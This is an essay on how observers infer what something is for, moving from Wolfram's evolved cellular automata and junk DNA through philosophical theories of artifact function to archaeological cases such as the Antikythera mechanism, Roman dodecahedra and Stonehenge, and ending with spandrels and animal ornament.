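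This result suggests that selecting a system for some purpose may leave a trace that an observer can see without knowing the purpose. But the trace is unreliable. Most of the rules that Wolfram evolved to die out after exactly 50 steps have no obvious mechanism, while some random rules produce orderly patterns and many of the other random rules have orderly patches.

An observer who used compressed size as a test would need to know how often it gives the wrong answer. For example, if 90% of evolved rules and 20% of random ones fell in the middle range, finding a rule in that range would multiply the odds that it had evolved by 4.5. Wolfram gives no such figures, and he hasn't tried to classify rules of unknown origin. He published the work as an essay on his own website, without peer review, and calls it "just a beginning".

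Wolfram also chose simple purposes. A row of 101 cells in four colors can have 4¹⁰¹, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰, different arrangements, but there are only about 3 × 10³⁸ rules, so the rules can produce at most about one arrangement in 20 billion trillion. He also took targets from the output of random rules, which guaranteed that at least one rule could produce them. The search easily found a rule that reproduced the row if the original pattern looked simple, but many errors usually remained after 10,000 attempts if it looked complicated. His evolved rules therefore mostly had simple purposes, and he limits his claim to such rules.

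Someone who wants random numbers will keep a rule such as Rule 30 *because* its pattern looks random. But compressed size would put that rule at the extreme that supposedly indicates no purpose.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Any rule that makes three solid blocks of color has to produce some order, no matter how it was found. Unlike the controls, the evolved rules also all descend from a blank rule, though the rise and fall in compressed size suggests that this ancestry isn't the whole explanation. Two closer controls would help. One would apply the same number of random changes to the blank rule, but with no target. The other would compare random rules that happen to meet an easy target, such as dying out within 50 steps, with rules that a search kept for meeting it.

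### From excess activity to a function

Even if a good control shows that real DNA is far more active than random DNA, the comparison doesn't show which sequences are responsible for the excess. If 80% of a collection is active and the chance rate is 60%, half the collection has a function, but this test can't show whether any particular active member belongs to that half. Cai (2026), in *"Dark" or "Junk"?*, reports a similar warning from Ganley that better experiments might put a limit on how much transcription comes from mutation bias, but it would still be very hard to tell bias from selection for any given transcript.

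A thing can also have a function and look just like the controls. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (Graur, Zheng and Azevedo, 2015) distinguishes "literal" DNA, where selection acts on the order of the letters, from "indifferent" DNA, where only its presence matters. A stretch that keeps two genes the right distance apart would be indifferent. Random letters would space the genes equally well, so a comparison with random letters would miss this function.

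Even when the excess is real and its source is known, its function may be unknown. Adey and colleagues say the RNA from the extra transcription might be useful, or the act of transcription might be, for instance by pushing proteins off the DNA. They say many start sites might also belong to stretches that control other genes. To choose among these possibilities, biologists have to change the DNA and see what goes wrong. The trace that Wolfram found in his automata has the same limitation. He says it appears more or less whatever the purpose was, so an observer can't tell from it whether a rule evolved to make three blocks of color or to do something else.

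## Artifacts: makers, users and culture

Comparing a thing with random controls can suggest that someone or something selected it, but not what for. If people made it, the obvious way to find out is to ask them. *Artifacts and Their Functions* (Eaton, 2020) quotes the philosopher Valerie Hardcastle, who thinks that to learn what a microwave oven is for, one only has to talk to the engineers. What the engineers say is certainly good evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether the engineers' intentions also make it true that the oven is for heating food, or whether that depends on how people use ovens or why manufacturers keep copying them.

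### What the maker meant

According to the *intention theory*, an artifact's function is whatever its maker or user intends it to do. Karen Neander, who explained the functions of organs by natural selection, argued in 1991 that artifacts need no such history. The designer only has to believe or hope that the thing will have some effect and select it for that effect. Someone who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel a new function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* adds John Searle's example of money. Gold and bitcoin have almost nothing physical in common, but both can serve as money because people collectively accept them as such.

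The intention theory easily accounts for prototypes that fail. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, imagines Otto Gideon Sundback, the inventor of the zipper, with an early version that won't close. Sundback could sensibly say that it is for joining two edges of cloth and doesn't work yet. The prototype has no successful ancestors and doesn't perform the task now, so theories that base function on either of these can't explain what it is for. But the intention theory would also assign a function to the time machine that Ali Razeghi claimed in 2013 to have invented. If a maker's hope is enough, an object's function may have no connection with anything the object can do, and an archaeologist couldn't discover it by testing the object.

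The theory must also limit whose intentions count. Artiga imagines deciding, in his living room, that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird nest. To keep such thoughts from creating functions, he counts only the intentions of people who have some control over the object, as designers, producers and users do.

New uses are harder to explain. Drivers now mostly use a car's cigarette lighter socket to power portable devices. If only the designers' intentions count, the socket is still for lighting cigarettes. If users' intentions count too, the theory correctly implies that the socket is for powering devices, but it also implies that a fork is for scraping burned pans whenever somebody uses one that way.

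Sometimes the maker intended a different use from the one the artifact came to have. Thomas Edison saw his phonograph of 1877 as a tool for dictation, talking books for the blind and recording the last words of the dying. Playing music was almost an afterthought, and he resisted it when he entered the phonograph business a decade later. Spencer Silver, whose adhesive ended up on Post-it notes, was trying to make an extremely strong glue.

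Eaton takes such cases to show that makers' intentions are often a reliable guide to function but don't constitute it. She also argues that it would take "magic or something like it" to transfer a person's goals into an inanimate object. This second argument seems weaker, because a giver's intention can make a vase a wedding present without transferring anything into the vase. A supporter of the intention theory can say the same about functions, but still has to explain cases like the phonograph.

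### What people do with it, and what they copy

Even if makers can be wrong about what an artifact is for, its function isn't simply whatever people do with it. Eaton cites a survey in which three of every ten paper clips got lost and only one in ten ever held papers together, yet paper clips are still for holding papers together. The fire extinguisher in her kitchen is for putting out fires, though it has never put one out. A spoon with a hole in it makes a good pot scrubber, but it is still a broken spoon, which means it can't do something it should be able to do.

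Eaton applies the idea of selected effects to artifacts. Objects vary, people copy the ones whose performance they value, and the performance that explains the copying is the function. The table fork, for example, developed from two-pronged carving and serving forks and had no single inventor. Later versions had three and then four tines, which carried food to the mouth better. Once people had forks to spear food with, their knives no longer needed sharp points. A fork is useful only to people with suitable food, habits and skills, so Eaton describes its selection as relative to a cultural "niche".

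On this theory, functions can also change. After digital media arrived in the 1980s, the people who still bought turntables were mostly audiophiles who liked the sound and disc jockeys who wanted to move the record by hand. Manufacturers went on making turntables for them, so turntables acquired new functions that Edison had not intended.

Artiga doubts that competition is necessary. He thinks his umbrella would have the same function even if no other kind of umbrella had ever existed. People copy many artifacts because they work, whether or not alternatives would have worked worse. If he is right, the history that matters for an artifact's function is successful copying, which is a weaker requirement than selection among rivals.

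Beth Preston accepts two kinds of function. An artifact's *proper function* comes from a history of reproduction, as in Millikan's theory, while its *system function* is its present causal role, as in Cummins's. A plate has the proper function of holding food, and it may also have the system function of catching water under a potted plant. Preston accepts that people have intentions, but argues that cultures reproduce those intentions along with objects, since nobody could intend to put a plate under a potted plant in a culture that lacked plates or potted plants.

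Artiga objects that Preston's view multiplies functions. A hammer in use would have the function of driving nails twice over, once because earlier hammers drove them and again because it is driving one now. That seems tolerable, because one function explains why the hammer exists and the other explains how the nail gets into the wall. An unsuccessful prototype, such as Sundback's first zipper, is a bigger problem. It has neither a history of reproduction nor a present role, so Preston would have to say that it wasn't for anything.

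### Use plans

In *Produced to Use* (2009), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas begin with the *use plan*, and they think other philosophers have started in the wrong place. A use plan is a series of actions, including the handling of objects, by which someone means to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, a person puts water in the pot, fills the filter with grounds, and so on. The functions of the pot and the filter are the capacities that help this plan succeed.

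Their theory gives conditions for ascribing a function. Suppose a person considers an object x, a use plan p for it, and a body of supporting evidence A. The person is justified in ascribing the capacity to φ to x as a function, relative to p and A, if and only if

- (I) the person believes that x has the capacity to φ, and that p achieves its goals partly because of this capacity;
- (C) the person can justify these beliefs on the basis of A; and
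- (E) the person has communicated p and these beliefs to others, or has received p along with testimony that its designer holds these beliefs.

The letters in ICE stand for intention, causal role and evolution. Evolution is included because plans pass from designers to users and among users. A car's engine noise fails condition (I) because nobody believes that the plan for getting to work succeeds because of the noise. Aspirin has two functions because it belongs to two plans: people take an occasional high dose to relieve pain and a daily low dose to prevent blood clots. The same tablet could be used in either plan.

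*Proper use* follows a plan that society has institutionalized, usually because recognized designers made it and passed it on. So opening paint cans with a screwdriver, however common, doesn't make the screwdriver a can opener. Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction by pointing out that designers can make mistakes, so a person may follow the proper plan exactly and get no result.

By itself, the plan theory counts too many things as artifacts. Under it, running water is a cleaning agent when someone washes her hair, and the Rhine is properly a coolant in one place and swimming water in another. Houkes and Vermaas therefore argue that human production makes something an artifact, while use plans determine what kind of artifact it is.

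Strictly, conditions (I), (C) and (E) describe when somebody is *entitled* to ascribe a function, and a person can be entitled to a false belief. The conditions also suggest why archaeology is hard. Someone who digs up a strange object may have plenty of evidence about its capacities but hasn't received a plan from anyone.

### Functions that nothing can perform

The nazar is an eye-shaped amulet that people in many countries use for protection against the evil eye. If there is no evil eye, no nazar has ever protected anyone from it. Yet a nazar seems to be for protection, just as an umbrella is for keeping off rain. Preston calls such cases *phantom functions*. She also mentions bug zappers, which are sold to reduce mosquitoes but, on some evidence, may increase them.

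According to the intention theory, an amulet's function is to protect its wearer, as long as somebody means it to. Theories based on successful copying have trouble with this function, because nobody can have copied nazars for protection that never happened. Their defenders could reply that amulets persist because they reassure people, and that reassurance is therefore their function. That may explain well why there are so many amulets, but most wearers would presumably deny that they wear one to feel better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a theorist might reasonably deny functions to a few failed prototypes, but that amulets, religious objects and ineffective medicines are too widespread to dismiss comfortably in the same way.

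On the use-plan theory, the verdict seems to depend on A. Nobody can justifiably ascribe protection to a nazar if A has to be acceptable to modern science, but many people can if the testimony of trusted elders is good enough.

Artiga proposes that function has clear and marginal cases. An object clearly has the function of doing F if people have reproduced its kind partly because it does F, and someone with control over the object intends it to do F. Hammers meet both conditions for driving nails. Artiga holds that meeting either condition is enough for a marginal function. An amulet meets only the second, while a totem pole, which may strengthen a group's identity without anyone intending that, meets only the first.

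He supports this by pointing out that marginal functions explain less. Anyone who knows what an umbrella is for can predict a good deal about its shape, but someone who knows what an amulet is for can predict hardly anything about its structure. The nazar fits this claim slightly less well, since a person who knew about the evil eye might have guessed that the amulet would look like an eye. Still, the general point seems right, because a function that an object can't perform does little to constrain its physical structure.

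### Rule 30 is put to use

Rule 30 came from a list of all the rules of its kind, made with no task in mind. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, Wolfram recalls that he published small pictures of it a couple of years before he saw anything remarkable in them. On June 1, 1984, he made a larger picture on a high-resolution printer, and the complexity was too obvious to ignore.

Mathematica used rule 30 to generate random integers from its first release. Each call to the function Random[Integer] ran one more step of the rule and returned the color of the center cell, as Wolfram explains. The pattern couldn't widen forever inside a computer, so the row wrapped around into a ring a few hundred cells wide. The sequence therefore had to repeat eventually, though typically only after more than a billion billion times the age of the universe. Mathematica 6.0 changed the default method, but according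 to MathWorld, users can still choose rule 30 under the name "Rule30CA".

In the interview *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, Wolfram (2016) compares this kind of work to mining. People dig up a material with unusual magnetic properties and then look for a way to use it. Rule 30 is like a shell that someone brings home from the beach to use as a paperweight. The philosopher Risto Hilpinen calls such unmodified but useful objects *naturefacts*. Nobody altered the rule's eight outputs to suit the job, although people did write the program around them.

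The theories give different dates for when rule 30 became something for generating random numbers:

| Theory | When it acquired the function | After Mathematica 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention theory | When someone chose it in the hope that it would supply random-looking numbers | It keeps the function wherever people still offer or choose it for this |
| Use plans | When that person could justify the choice and had told others how to use it | The optional method still comes with a plan |
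| Preston's system function | When a running program first drew numbers from it | Only programs that still run it give it this function |
| Preston's proper function | When people made new copies because earlier ones had supplied good numbers | New copies have it if that is still why people make them |
| Eaton's selection history | When people preferred it to alternatives for copying because it worked | It could shift, for example to keeping old programs working |

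None of these theories dates the function to the original list or the 1984 printout, when the rule was only something to study. The dates they do give may be close together, because programmers who tested the generator and then shipped thousands of copies could have met all five conditions within a short time.

If the project had failed because the numbers contained an obvious pattern, and the programmers had deleted the code the same afternoon, the intention theory would imply that rule 30 had briefly been a random number generator that didn't work. Eaton's theory would imply that it had never been one. Even though the project succeeded, the plan theory has the odd consequence that only people who knew Random[Integer] used rule 30 could ascribe a function to the rule. Most people who called the command had probably never heard of rule 30, so they could ascribe a function only to the command.

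### Three versions of the context thesis

Wolfram often links purpose to history and culture. The claim that purpose depends on context can mean several things, which differ a great deal in strength:

- *Recognition*: people need historical or cultural context to recognize what a thing is for.
- *Constitution*: a thing's own context, such as its makers, users or past, helps make its purpose what it is.
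- *Observer-dependence*: a thing has no purpose apart from the context of whoever is considering it.

Many of Wolfram's arguments support only the claim about recognition. He notes that ideas about the purposes of archaeological objects mostly come from comparing them with similar-looking objects in use today. He finds it very hard to imagine the range of purposes people had for the first known stone tools, which are 2.6 million years old. In the 2016 interview, he asks how extraterrestrials could arrange stars to show that they had done it on purpose. Physical processes might produce a straight line or a triangle, and people on Earth wouldn't recognize a piece of alien art. The art example counts against observer-dependence, because the art has a purpose even though the observers miss it.

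Wolfram's argument for constitution starts from the claim that brains and clouds carry out computations of broadly equivalent sophistication. If so, sophistication can't be what gives people purposes that clouds lack. He finds the difference in the particulars of human biology, psychology and culture, and concludes that purpose "comes from history". Even if he is right about brains and clouds, something other than history could explain the difference. A person who puts on a coat when cold is correcting a departure from a goal, and an ordinary cloud may have nothing that works that way.

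John Horgan once asked Stephen Wolfram what goal would be the most meaningful for any intelligence to pursue. Wolfram answered that the idea of a meaningful goal relies on a whole cultural context, so the question has no useful abstract answer (*Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, 2017). His answer concerns which goals are worth having, and a creature could still have a goal that seemed pointless to every culture on Earth.

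Wolfram comes closest to observer-dependence when he denies that there is any "abstract" purpose and points out that people can describe any system by its purpose or by its mechanism. But a purpose that isn't abstract might depend on the thing's own history rather than the observer's. And Wolfram accepts that describing a system by a purpose doesn't settle whether someone created it for that purpose.

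Organisms are a problem for the view that functions depend on observers. On the selected-effects theory, hearts had their function long before anyone could describe it. On the causal-role theory, the observer chooses which capacity of the animal to explain, but does not determine what the heart contributes to that capacity. A hungry dog also looks for food regardless of how anyone describes its behavior.

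The view that purposes depend on the observer also has trouble explaining mistakes. Aristotle thought that the brain served to cool the blood. If the view were right, the brain would have been for cooling in his culture and for something else in ours, and later physicians wouldn't have corrected him. A defender can reply that Aristotle was wrong about what the brain does, which is a mistake on anyone's view. That reply isn't available when the effect is real, as in Eaton's example of an archaeologist from Mars who finds a steel belt buckle and knows only that it once stopped a bullet. Even if everyone on Mars agreed that the buckle was for stopping bullets, they would be wrong, because people had made and copied such buckles to fasten belts.

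People can also make the opposite mistake and take something people made for a natural feature. Wolfram was looking for signs of purpose on Earth that are visible from space, and one candidate was a nearly perfect circle around a volcano in New Zealand. The country's geological survey asked him not to describe the volcano as circular. The circle was the boundary of a national park, and it was visible because animals grazed on only one side of it.

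Observer-dependence, the view that a system's function depends on an observer, is more plausible if makers and users count as observers of their own objects. But for artifacts, it is then hard to distinguish from constitution, the view that makers and users give an object its function, which most of the theories in this section accept in some form.

### The Antikythera mechanism

In 1901, a first-century BC shipwreck off the Greek coast yielded a corroded bronze device with a hand crank and interlocking gears. Archaeology Magazine's *New Study Suggests Antikythera Mechanism Had Design Flaws* (2025) reports that archaeologists believe people could use it to predict eclipses and the movements of the planets. Wolfram recalls that the object looked like a lump of gunk until it broke in two and revealed its cogs. People then knew at once that someone had made it for a purpose, because cogs are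 part of the history of human engineering, but they couldn't tell from the cogs what kind of machine it was.

X-ray imaging allowed researchers to measure gears hidden inside the fragments and count or estimate their teeth. In the reconstructed gear train for the Moon, the numbers of teeth give

(64/38) × (48/24) × (127/32) = 254/19,

so 19 turns at one end produce 254 turns at the other. To someone who knows no astronomy, this is just a fraction. But the Moon travels around the sky, relative to the stars, almost exactly 254 times in 19 years. The number 127 is prime, so a maker who wanted this ratio from gears needed one whose tooth count was a multiple of 127, an awkward number to cut. Ancient astronomers also knew the 19-year cycle before the device existed, which makes it much better evidence than a task that somebody thought up after counting the teeth.

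The inscriptions provide something closer to the testimony that Houkes and Vermaas require. One spiral dial represents the Saros, a cycle of 223 lunar months (about 18 years) after which eclipses recur in a similar pattern, and the maker engraved the eclipses on it. Even so, Wolfram thinks the device's purpose is very hard to work out without tracing a long tradition of astronomical clocks and orreries, which are mechanical models of the planets. This context helped modern people recognize the purpose, but if the reconstruction is right, the device was for showing the heavens even during the centuries when nobody knew it existed.

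Whether it did this well is less clear. Szigety and Arenas (2025), in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, simulated its gears, whose teeth are triangular, unlike those of modern gears. They combined Alan Thorndike's solution for the uneven motion that such teeth cause with Mike Edmunds's model of manufacturing errors. The shape of the teeth caused few problems, but under their assumptions, the manufacturing errors in Edmunds's model "exceed the tolerable limits required to prevent failures" (quoted in ScienceAlert's *Mysterious Antikythera Mechanism May Actually Be a Toy, Study Says*), and the gears would have jammed.

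The headline goes further than the simulation. Szigety and Arenas urge caution, and there is a good reason for it. ASME's *Celestial Gearbox*, by a team at Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, describes how the researchers tried to recover the gears' original dimensions after 2,100 years in the sea. For a gear with triangular teeth, they define the module as

m = d/z,

where d is the diameter at the tips of the teeth and z is the number of teeth. They found that one module would fit all the gears, and used it to design a working model. But ASME also warns that estimates of the original shapes come with large error bars. Some of the irregularity in today's gears may therefore be damage, in which case the ancient gears could have run more smoothly than the simulated ones. The working model doesn't settle this either, because it shows what the design can do with accurate gears and not how accurately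 the ancient maker cut them.

If the mechanism did jam, it would still be a device for showing the heavens under the intention theory, though a bad one. Under Eaton's theory, it would have that function only if it came from a line of similar devices that people had copied because they showed the heavens. It could also have been a toy or a showpiece, but a toy that models the sky needs the same gear ratios and much the same inscriptions. Wear from long use might help distinguish a showpiece from an instrument, if any has survived the corrosion.

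## Functional, ornamental and ceremonial features

In 1973, archaeologists found a polished stone axe head beside the Sweet Track, a wooden walkway that people built across a marsh in Somerset, England, in about 3800 BC. The stone came from the Alps, and the blade had apparently never cut anything. The axe head was clearly made by people, but its edge and polish could have been meant for chopping, display or a ritual at the water's edge. The blade may also be unused because someone accidentally dropped the axe when it was new.

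Wolfram says that when we look at objects from unfamiliar areas of human life, it can be very hard to tell which features are "immediately purposeful", which are unintentional, and which are mainly ornamental or ceremonial. The distinction is useful, but the categories overlap, because ornaments and ceremonies can serve a purpose even when they have no direct practical use. A crown shows who is king, and a yearly feast may keep neighboring villages on good enough terms to help each other in a bad year. A feature with no practical use may be an ornament, part of a ceremony or a by-product.

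One feature can also belong in more than one of these categories. Grinding the edge of a stone axe helps it cut and makes it less likely to chip. Polishing the rest of the head probably adds little to either benefit, but it takes many hours, and anyone who knows stone can see how much work went into it.

By-products can look at least as deliberate as ornaments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that an unmodified stone soon becomes spherical if people use it as a hammer, even if nobody wanted a sphere. The same article notes that Hilpinen calls unintended products of work, such as sawdust, "residue". It adds that archaeologists study the chips from toolmaking as closely as the tools, because the chips show how people worked.

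The wall panels of Cambridge North station carry a Rule 30 pattern as ornament, though many other patterns would have worked equally well as cladding. The architects also meant the pattern as a tribute to Conway, who had worked in Cambridge. They described it as based on his Game of Life, but they had used the wrong cellular automaton. The pattern works as decoration but fails as a tribute, and nobody could tell from the panels alone that the architects had intended one.

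### Style and function

Archaeologists have argued for decades about how to separate function from style. In 1978, Robert Dunnell proposed a division based on evolution. *Stone tools, style, and social identity* (Barton 1997) explains that, under this division, a trait is functional if selection affects it, and stylistic if selection affects it so little that social learning and chance can account for how it varies over time and space. The sharpness of an arrowhead would normally be functional. A zigzag on a pot would be stylistic if potters who drew zigzags did no better or worse than potters who drew stripes, and people were no more likely to copy zigzags than stripes.

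This makes a prediction, which is that stylistic traits should drift. Suppose there are 100 potters in each generation, each copies the design of a randomly chosen potter from the generation before, and half of the earlier potters drew zigzags. On average 50 of the new potters will draw them too, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

Random copying can easily produce a change from 50 to 58, but a jump from 50 to 90 is almost impossible unless something favored zigzags.

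Neiman (1995), in *Stylistic Variation in Evolutionary Perspective*, used models of this sort to work out what drift should do to the diversity of decoration, and applied them to prehistoric pottery from Illinois. If each of N potters has a small chance μ of inventing a new design instead of copying one, then in the long run the chance that two randomly chosen pots share a design is about

F = 1/(1 + 2Nμ).

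If decoration changes by drift alone, with 100 potters and a 1% chance of invention, the chance F that two pots match is about one in three. Potters may be conforming to a favorite if pots match much more often than that, or people may prefer novelty if matches are much rarer. Decoration on early Neolithic pottery from Central Europe, for example, changed in ways that drift alone doesn't predict.

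Even a perfect fit to a drift model would not show that decoration had no purpose. Drift among designs shows that it made little difference which design a potter chose, but having some design may still have mattered a great deal, for example if nobody would serve guests from a plain pot. Similarly, the presence of a stretch of DNA can matter even when its sequence doesn't.

James Sackett had already offered a rival view in *The Meaning of Style in Archaeology* (1977), where he treats style as the complement of function. Style is a characteristic way of doing something, peculiar to a time and place. He later called this *isochrestic* variation, from Greek words for "equal" and "use". There are many equally good ways to make a spear point for killing reindeer, and any one society uses only a few, which its members learn as they grow up. On this view, style lies in the choice among equivalents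 rather than in something added to the useful parts, so it can be in the angle of a cutting edge as much as in a painted band.

Sackett's view fits many objects better than a division into useful parts and decorated parts. Michael Shanks and Christopher Tilley point out in *Style and Ideology* that a storage jar stores things equally well whether its profile is curved or angular, so its function explains very little of its shape. They agree with Sackett that style runs through the whole object, but they object to his claim that isochrestic variation needs no further explanation, because this leaves out what the variation meant to the people who made the objects.

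The arrows of the San, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari in southern Africa, became the test case. Polly Wiessner, in *Style and Social Information in Kalahari San Projectile Points*, studied how the points vary between groups and argued that some of their features carry social information. Sackett (1985), in *Style and Ethnicity in the Kalahari*, accepted that the San can read group identity from an arrow, but denied that the makers put it there on purpose. His explanation, which did not persuade Wiessner, was that people who learn to make arrows in the same camp will make similar arrows, so a stranger can tell where they learned, much as one can from an accent.

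The disagreement is about whether the information in an object's style is a function or a by-product, and people's ability to read it doesn't settle the question. A better test is whether makers exaggerate differences in style when strangers are likely to see them. Martin Wobst predicted in 1977 that if people use style to send messages, it should be most marked on things that socially distant people can see, such as hats. However, Ian Hodder found that even the position of a hearth inside a house can mark group identity. That counts against Wobst's prediction, though people may use the hearth to send messages to their own family.

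### The ritual label

Archaeologists have often identified ceremonial features by elimination. Paul Bahn joked in 1989 that "ritual" was an "all purpose explanation used where nothing else comes to mind". Joanna Brück makes this criticism seriously in *Ritual and Rationality* (1999), arguing that the concept of ritual is a product of European thought since the Enlightenment. She argues that scholars call an action ritual when it seems impractical by modern Western standards, then use that impracticality as the main way to recognize ritual at archaeological sites.

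Brück objects that the people concerned usually thought such actions worked. A farmer might bury a quern (a stone for grinding grain) under the floor of a new house so that the household would have enough to eat. We would call that a ritual and the plowing practical, but the farmer may see both as parts of getting a good harvest. Brück says that many societies don't distinguish ritual from secular action at all. She adds that the label "ritual" also distorts our view of practical work, because archaeologists then assume that farming and cooking followed a universal logic of efficiency.

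She is surely right that "we can't see the use of it" is a poor reason to call something ceremonial. It is less clear that archaeologists should therefore give up the category. Šeiner (2014), in *„Ritual“ in Archaeology*, a student essay, replies that zoologists don't stop using the category "crustacean" because crabs don't use it. This reply works if "ritual" has a definition that doesn't depend on uselessness, such as formal, repeated action that follows a script, but it doesn't justify applying the word to any object with no known use. Šeiner's example is a blade too thin to cut with, which archaeologists readily call a ritual tool although it could equally have been a toy or an ornament.

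### Roman dodecahedra

A Roman dodecahedron is a hollow copper-alloy object with twelve faces, a round hole in each face and a knob at every corner. About 130 are known, mostly from northern Europe and Britain and none from Italy, according to The Conversation's *Beautifully crafted Roman dodecahedron discovered in Lincoln*. No known Roman text or picture refers to them. The encyclopedia article *Roman dodecahedron* counts more than fifty published explanations, and Archaeology magazine's list includes toys, dice, maces, slingstones and range-finders. Others have proposed knitting tools, religious objects and showpieces that proved a metalworker's skill.

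In January 2023, the Flemish heritage agency announced that a metal detectorist had found a fragment of a Roman dodecahedron near Kortessem in Belgium. That June, volunteers digging at Norton Disney, near Lincoln, found a complete one. It shows no wear, is about 8 centimeters across, weighs 245 grams and is made of 75% copper, 18% lead and 7% tin.

Popular Science reports that the Norton Disney group ruled out measurement because dodecahedra have no standard size, and ruled out tools because they lack the wear that blades have. The group leans toward magic, ritual or religion. Both arguments rule out less than they seem to. The lack of a standard size counts against a shared unit of measurement, but an owner could still have calibrated a single instrument for private use. The lack of wear is strong evidence against a mace but very weak evidence against a candle stand or anything else that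 people handled gently. Even if dodecahedra weren't tools, they could have been toys or showpieces rather than religious objects.

The find-spot is better evidence, because this dodecahedron was still where someone had left it. Language Log's *New revelations and declarations about dodecahedrons* quotes a description saying that someone deliberately placed it in a hole or quarry pit with 4th-century pottery. But people bury things for safekeeping as well as for religious reasons, and a burial shows only how an object's use ended. Other dodecahedra have come from graves, military sites, baths, a theater, a riverbed and a coin hoard, which together don't point to any single activity. The hoard suggests that somebody thought a dodecahedron worth saving.

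The knitting theory has become popular because people have used replicas to knit the fingers of gloves. This shows only that a dodecahedron can do the job, as many other objects could. A ring of pegs in a piece of wood would also work and cost far less. The theory also doesn't explain why the holes differ in size, since the width of the knitted tube depends on the spacing of the knobs, which is much the same on every face.

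Roman writers' failure to mention dodecahedra is also weak evidence. A member of the group that found the Norton Disney example says in The Conversation that we would expect pictures of them if they were important. That seems fair for an object important throughout the empire, but it is less convincing for a regional one that never reached Italy, the source of a large share of the surviving texts and paintings.

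### Stonehenge

The evidence at Stonehenge supports a much firmer conclusion about the main axis than about the whole monument. Wolfram wrote in 2002 that stone circles presumably served some community purpose, but that little more could convincingly be said. His general doubts about prehistoric alignments now seem excessive for Stonehenge's main axis, which points to midsummer sunrise in one direction and midwinter sunset in the other. The Avenue, an earthwork approach, follows the same line for its first stretch. The builders put the tallest pair of uprights across the axis, and a 2012 laser survey found that they had worked the stones most finely on the side that people coming up the Avenue would see.

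Most other alignments are weaker, since a monument with many stones offers many lines to try. Take the twelve directions where the Sun and Moon rise and set at the extremes of their cycles, and count a line as a hit if it comes within one degree of any of them. The hits cover 24 of the 360 degrees. Ten stones give 45 pairs, or 90 directions, so stones scattered at random would produce

90 × 24/360 = 6 hits

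on average. As with active DNA, the number of hits means little without the number expected by chance.

The four Station Stones at Stonehenge, two of which survive, formed a rectangle whose long sides point roughly to where the Moon rises at its farthest south, which happens every 18.6 years. Researchers went to watch the event in 2024 and 2025. But the rectangle's short sides run parallel to the solar axis, and at Stonehenge's latitude the two directions happen to be nearly at right angles. Anyone who laid out a rectangle along the solar axis would therefore have produced the lunar alignment, whether or not they intended it. Watching the Moon rise in line with the stones can confirm the alignment, but it can't show that the builders meant to create it.

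Timothy Darvill proposed in 2022 that Stonehenge was a calendar. He reads the 30 uprights of the main circle as the days of a month. In his account, twelve months make 360 days, the five great trilithons (pairs of uprights with a stone across the top) add five more, and the four Station Stones keep track of leap years. Giulio Magli and Juan Antonio Belmonte replied in 2023 that nothing in the monument represents the number twelve, which the count needs. They added that the Sun's rising point barely moves around the solstice, so the axis couldn't have identified the exact day. As with a task proposed for a mechanism after counting its gear teeth, the theory may fit the numbers only because it was chosen to fit them.

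Archaeologists are more certain of what people did around Stonehenge than of why they did it. People buried cremated bodies there for several centuries from about 3000 BC. At Durrington Walls, a settlement 3 kilometers away, they killed many pigs at around nine months old, which suggests midwinter feasts if the pigs were born in spring. Fat residues in pottery from the settlement show that pots from the ceremonial areas had mostly held dairy foods, while those from the houses had also held a good deal of meat.

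The best-known analogy with a living society dates from 1998, when Mike Parker Pearson and the Malagasy archaeologist Ramilisonina compared Stonehenge with Madagascar, where people build in stone for the ancestors and in wood for the living. They proposed the same division in Britain, with the dead at Stonehenge and the living around the timber circles at Durrington Walls. Later digs found houses at Durrington. This was a success for the analogy, although houses could also have been predicted from the builders' need for somewhere to sleep.

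In August 2024, Anthony Clarke and colleagues traced Stonehenge's six-ton Altar Stone to northeast Scotland, about 750 kilometers away. Archaeologists already knew that the smaller bluestones came from Wales. That December, Parker Pearson and colleagues argued that Stonehenge was partly a monument of unification, which brought together stones from distant communities. The distances make it very hard to believe that the builders only wanted building material. But a conqueror collecting trophies or a pilgrim bringing a sacred rock might have moved the same stones, so unification is still a conjecture.

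### Spandrels

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's most famous example of a by-product comes from St. Mark's in Venice. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979) describes the main dome, which rests on four round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each spandrel has a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, who represents one of the four biblical rivers. On their account, the arches and dome produced the spaces and the artists then made use of them, although the design fits so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for it.

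In "The Spandrels of San Marco", Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of assuming that each part of an animal is an adaptation for something, like a visitor to the church who assumes that the triangular spaces between its arches were built to hold mosaics. Gould later gave the example of the hollow that forms along the axis of a snail's shell when the shell grows in a coil around it. A few species brood their eggs in the hollow, but most snails that have one don't, which suggests that it is there because of the coiling.

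Dennett and others replied that this description of the architecture is wrong. These spaces are properly called *pendentives*, and a builder could have filled the corners in other ways, such as with small arches set across them. If so, the builders of St. Mark's may have chosen pendentives partly because they give mosaics a good surface, which would make decoration one of their functions after all. This objection weakens the example more than the general idea, because the geometry of a round dome on a square base still requires something to fill the corners, even if the builders chose its exact shape. Sackett's account of style applies to that choice among workable ways to fill a corner.

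"By-product" and "ornament" can also both be correct descriptions of the spandrels, because the space may be a by-product but the gold on it is certainly ornament.

### Animal ornament

Biologists have a similar argument about the peacock's train. Darwin thought such ornaments evolved because females preferred them, which leaves open why females have those preferences. One of the two main answers is that an ornament carries information. Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that an ornament that handicaps a male is a reliable sign of quality because a weak male can't sustain it. The other answer, which goes back to Ronald Fisher, is that the preference can be arbitrary.

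Arbitrary mating preferences can sustain themselves. A female who prefers long tails tends to have sons with long tails and daughters who prefer them, so the genes for the tail and the preference come to be inherited together. Suppose a long tail cuts a male's chance of surviving to breed by 20%. Long-tailed males will still leave as many offspring on average as short-tailed males if those that survive get 25% more matings, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In a population with stronger preferences, a tail that halves survival does equally well if it doubles the survivors' matings. These balance points form a line, and populations can drift along it toward quite different ornaments, none of which indicates a male's health.

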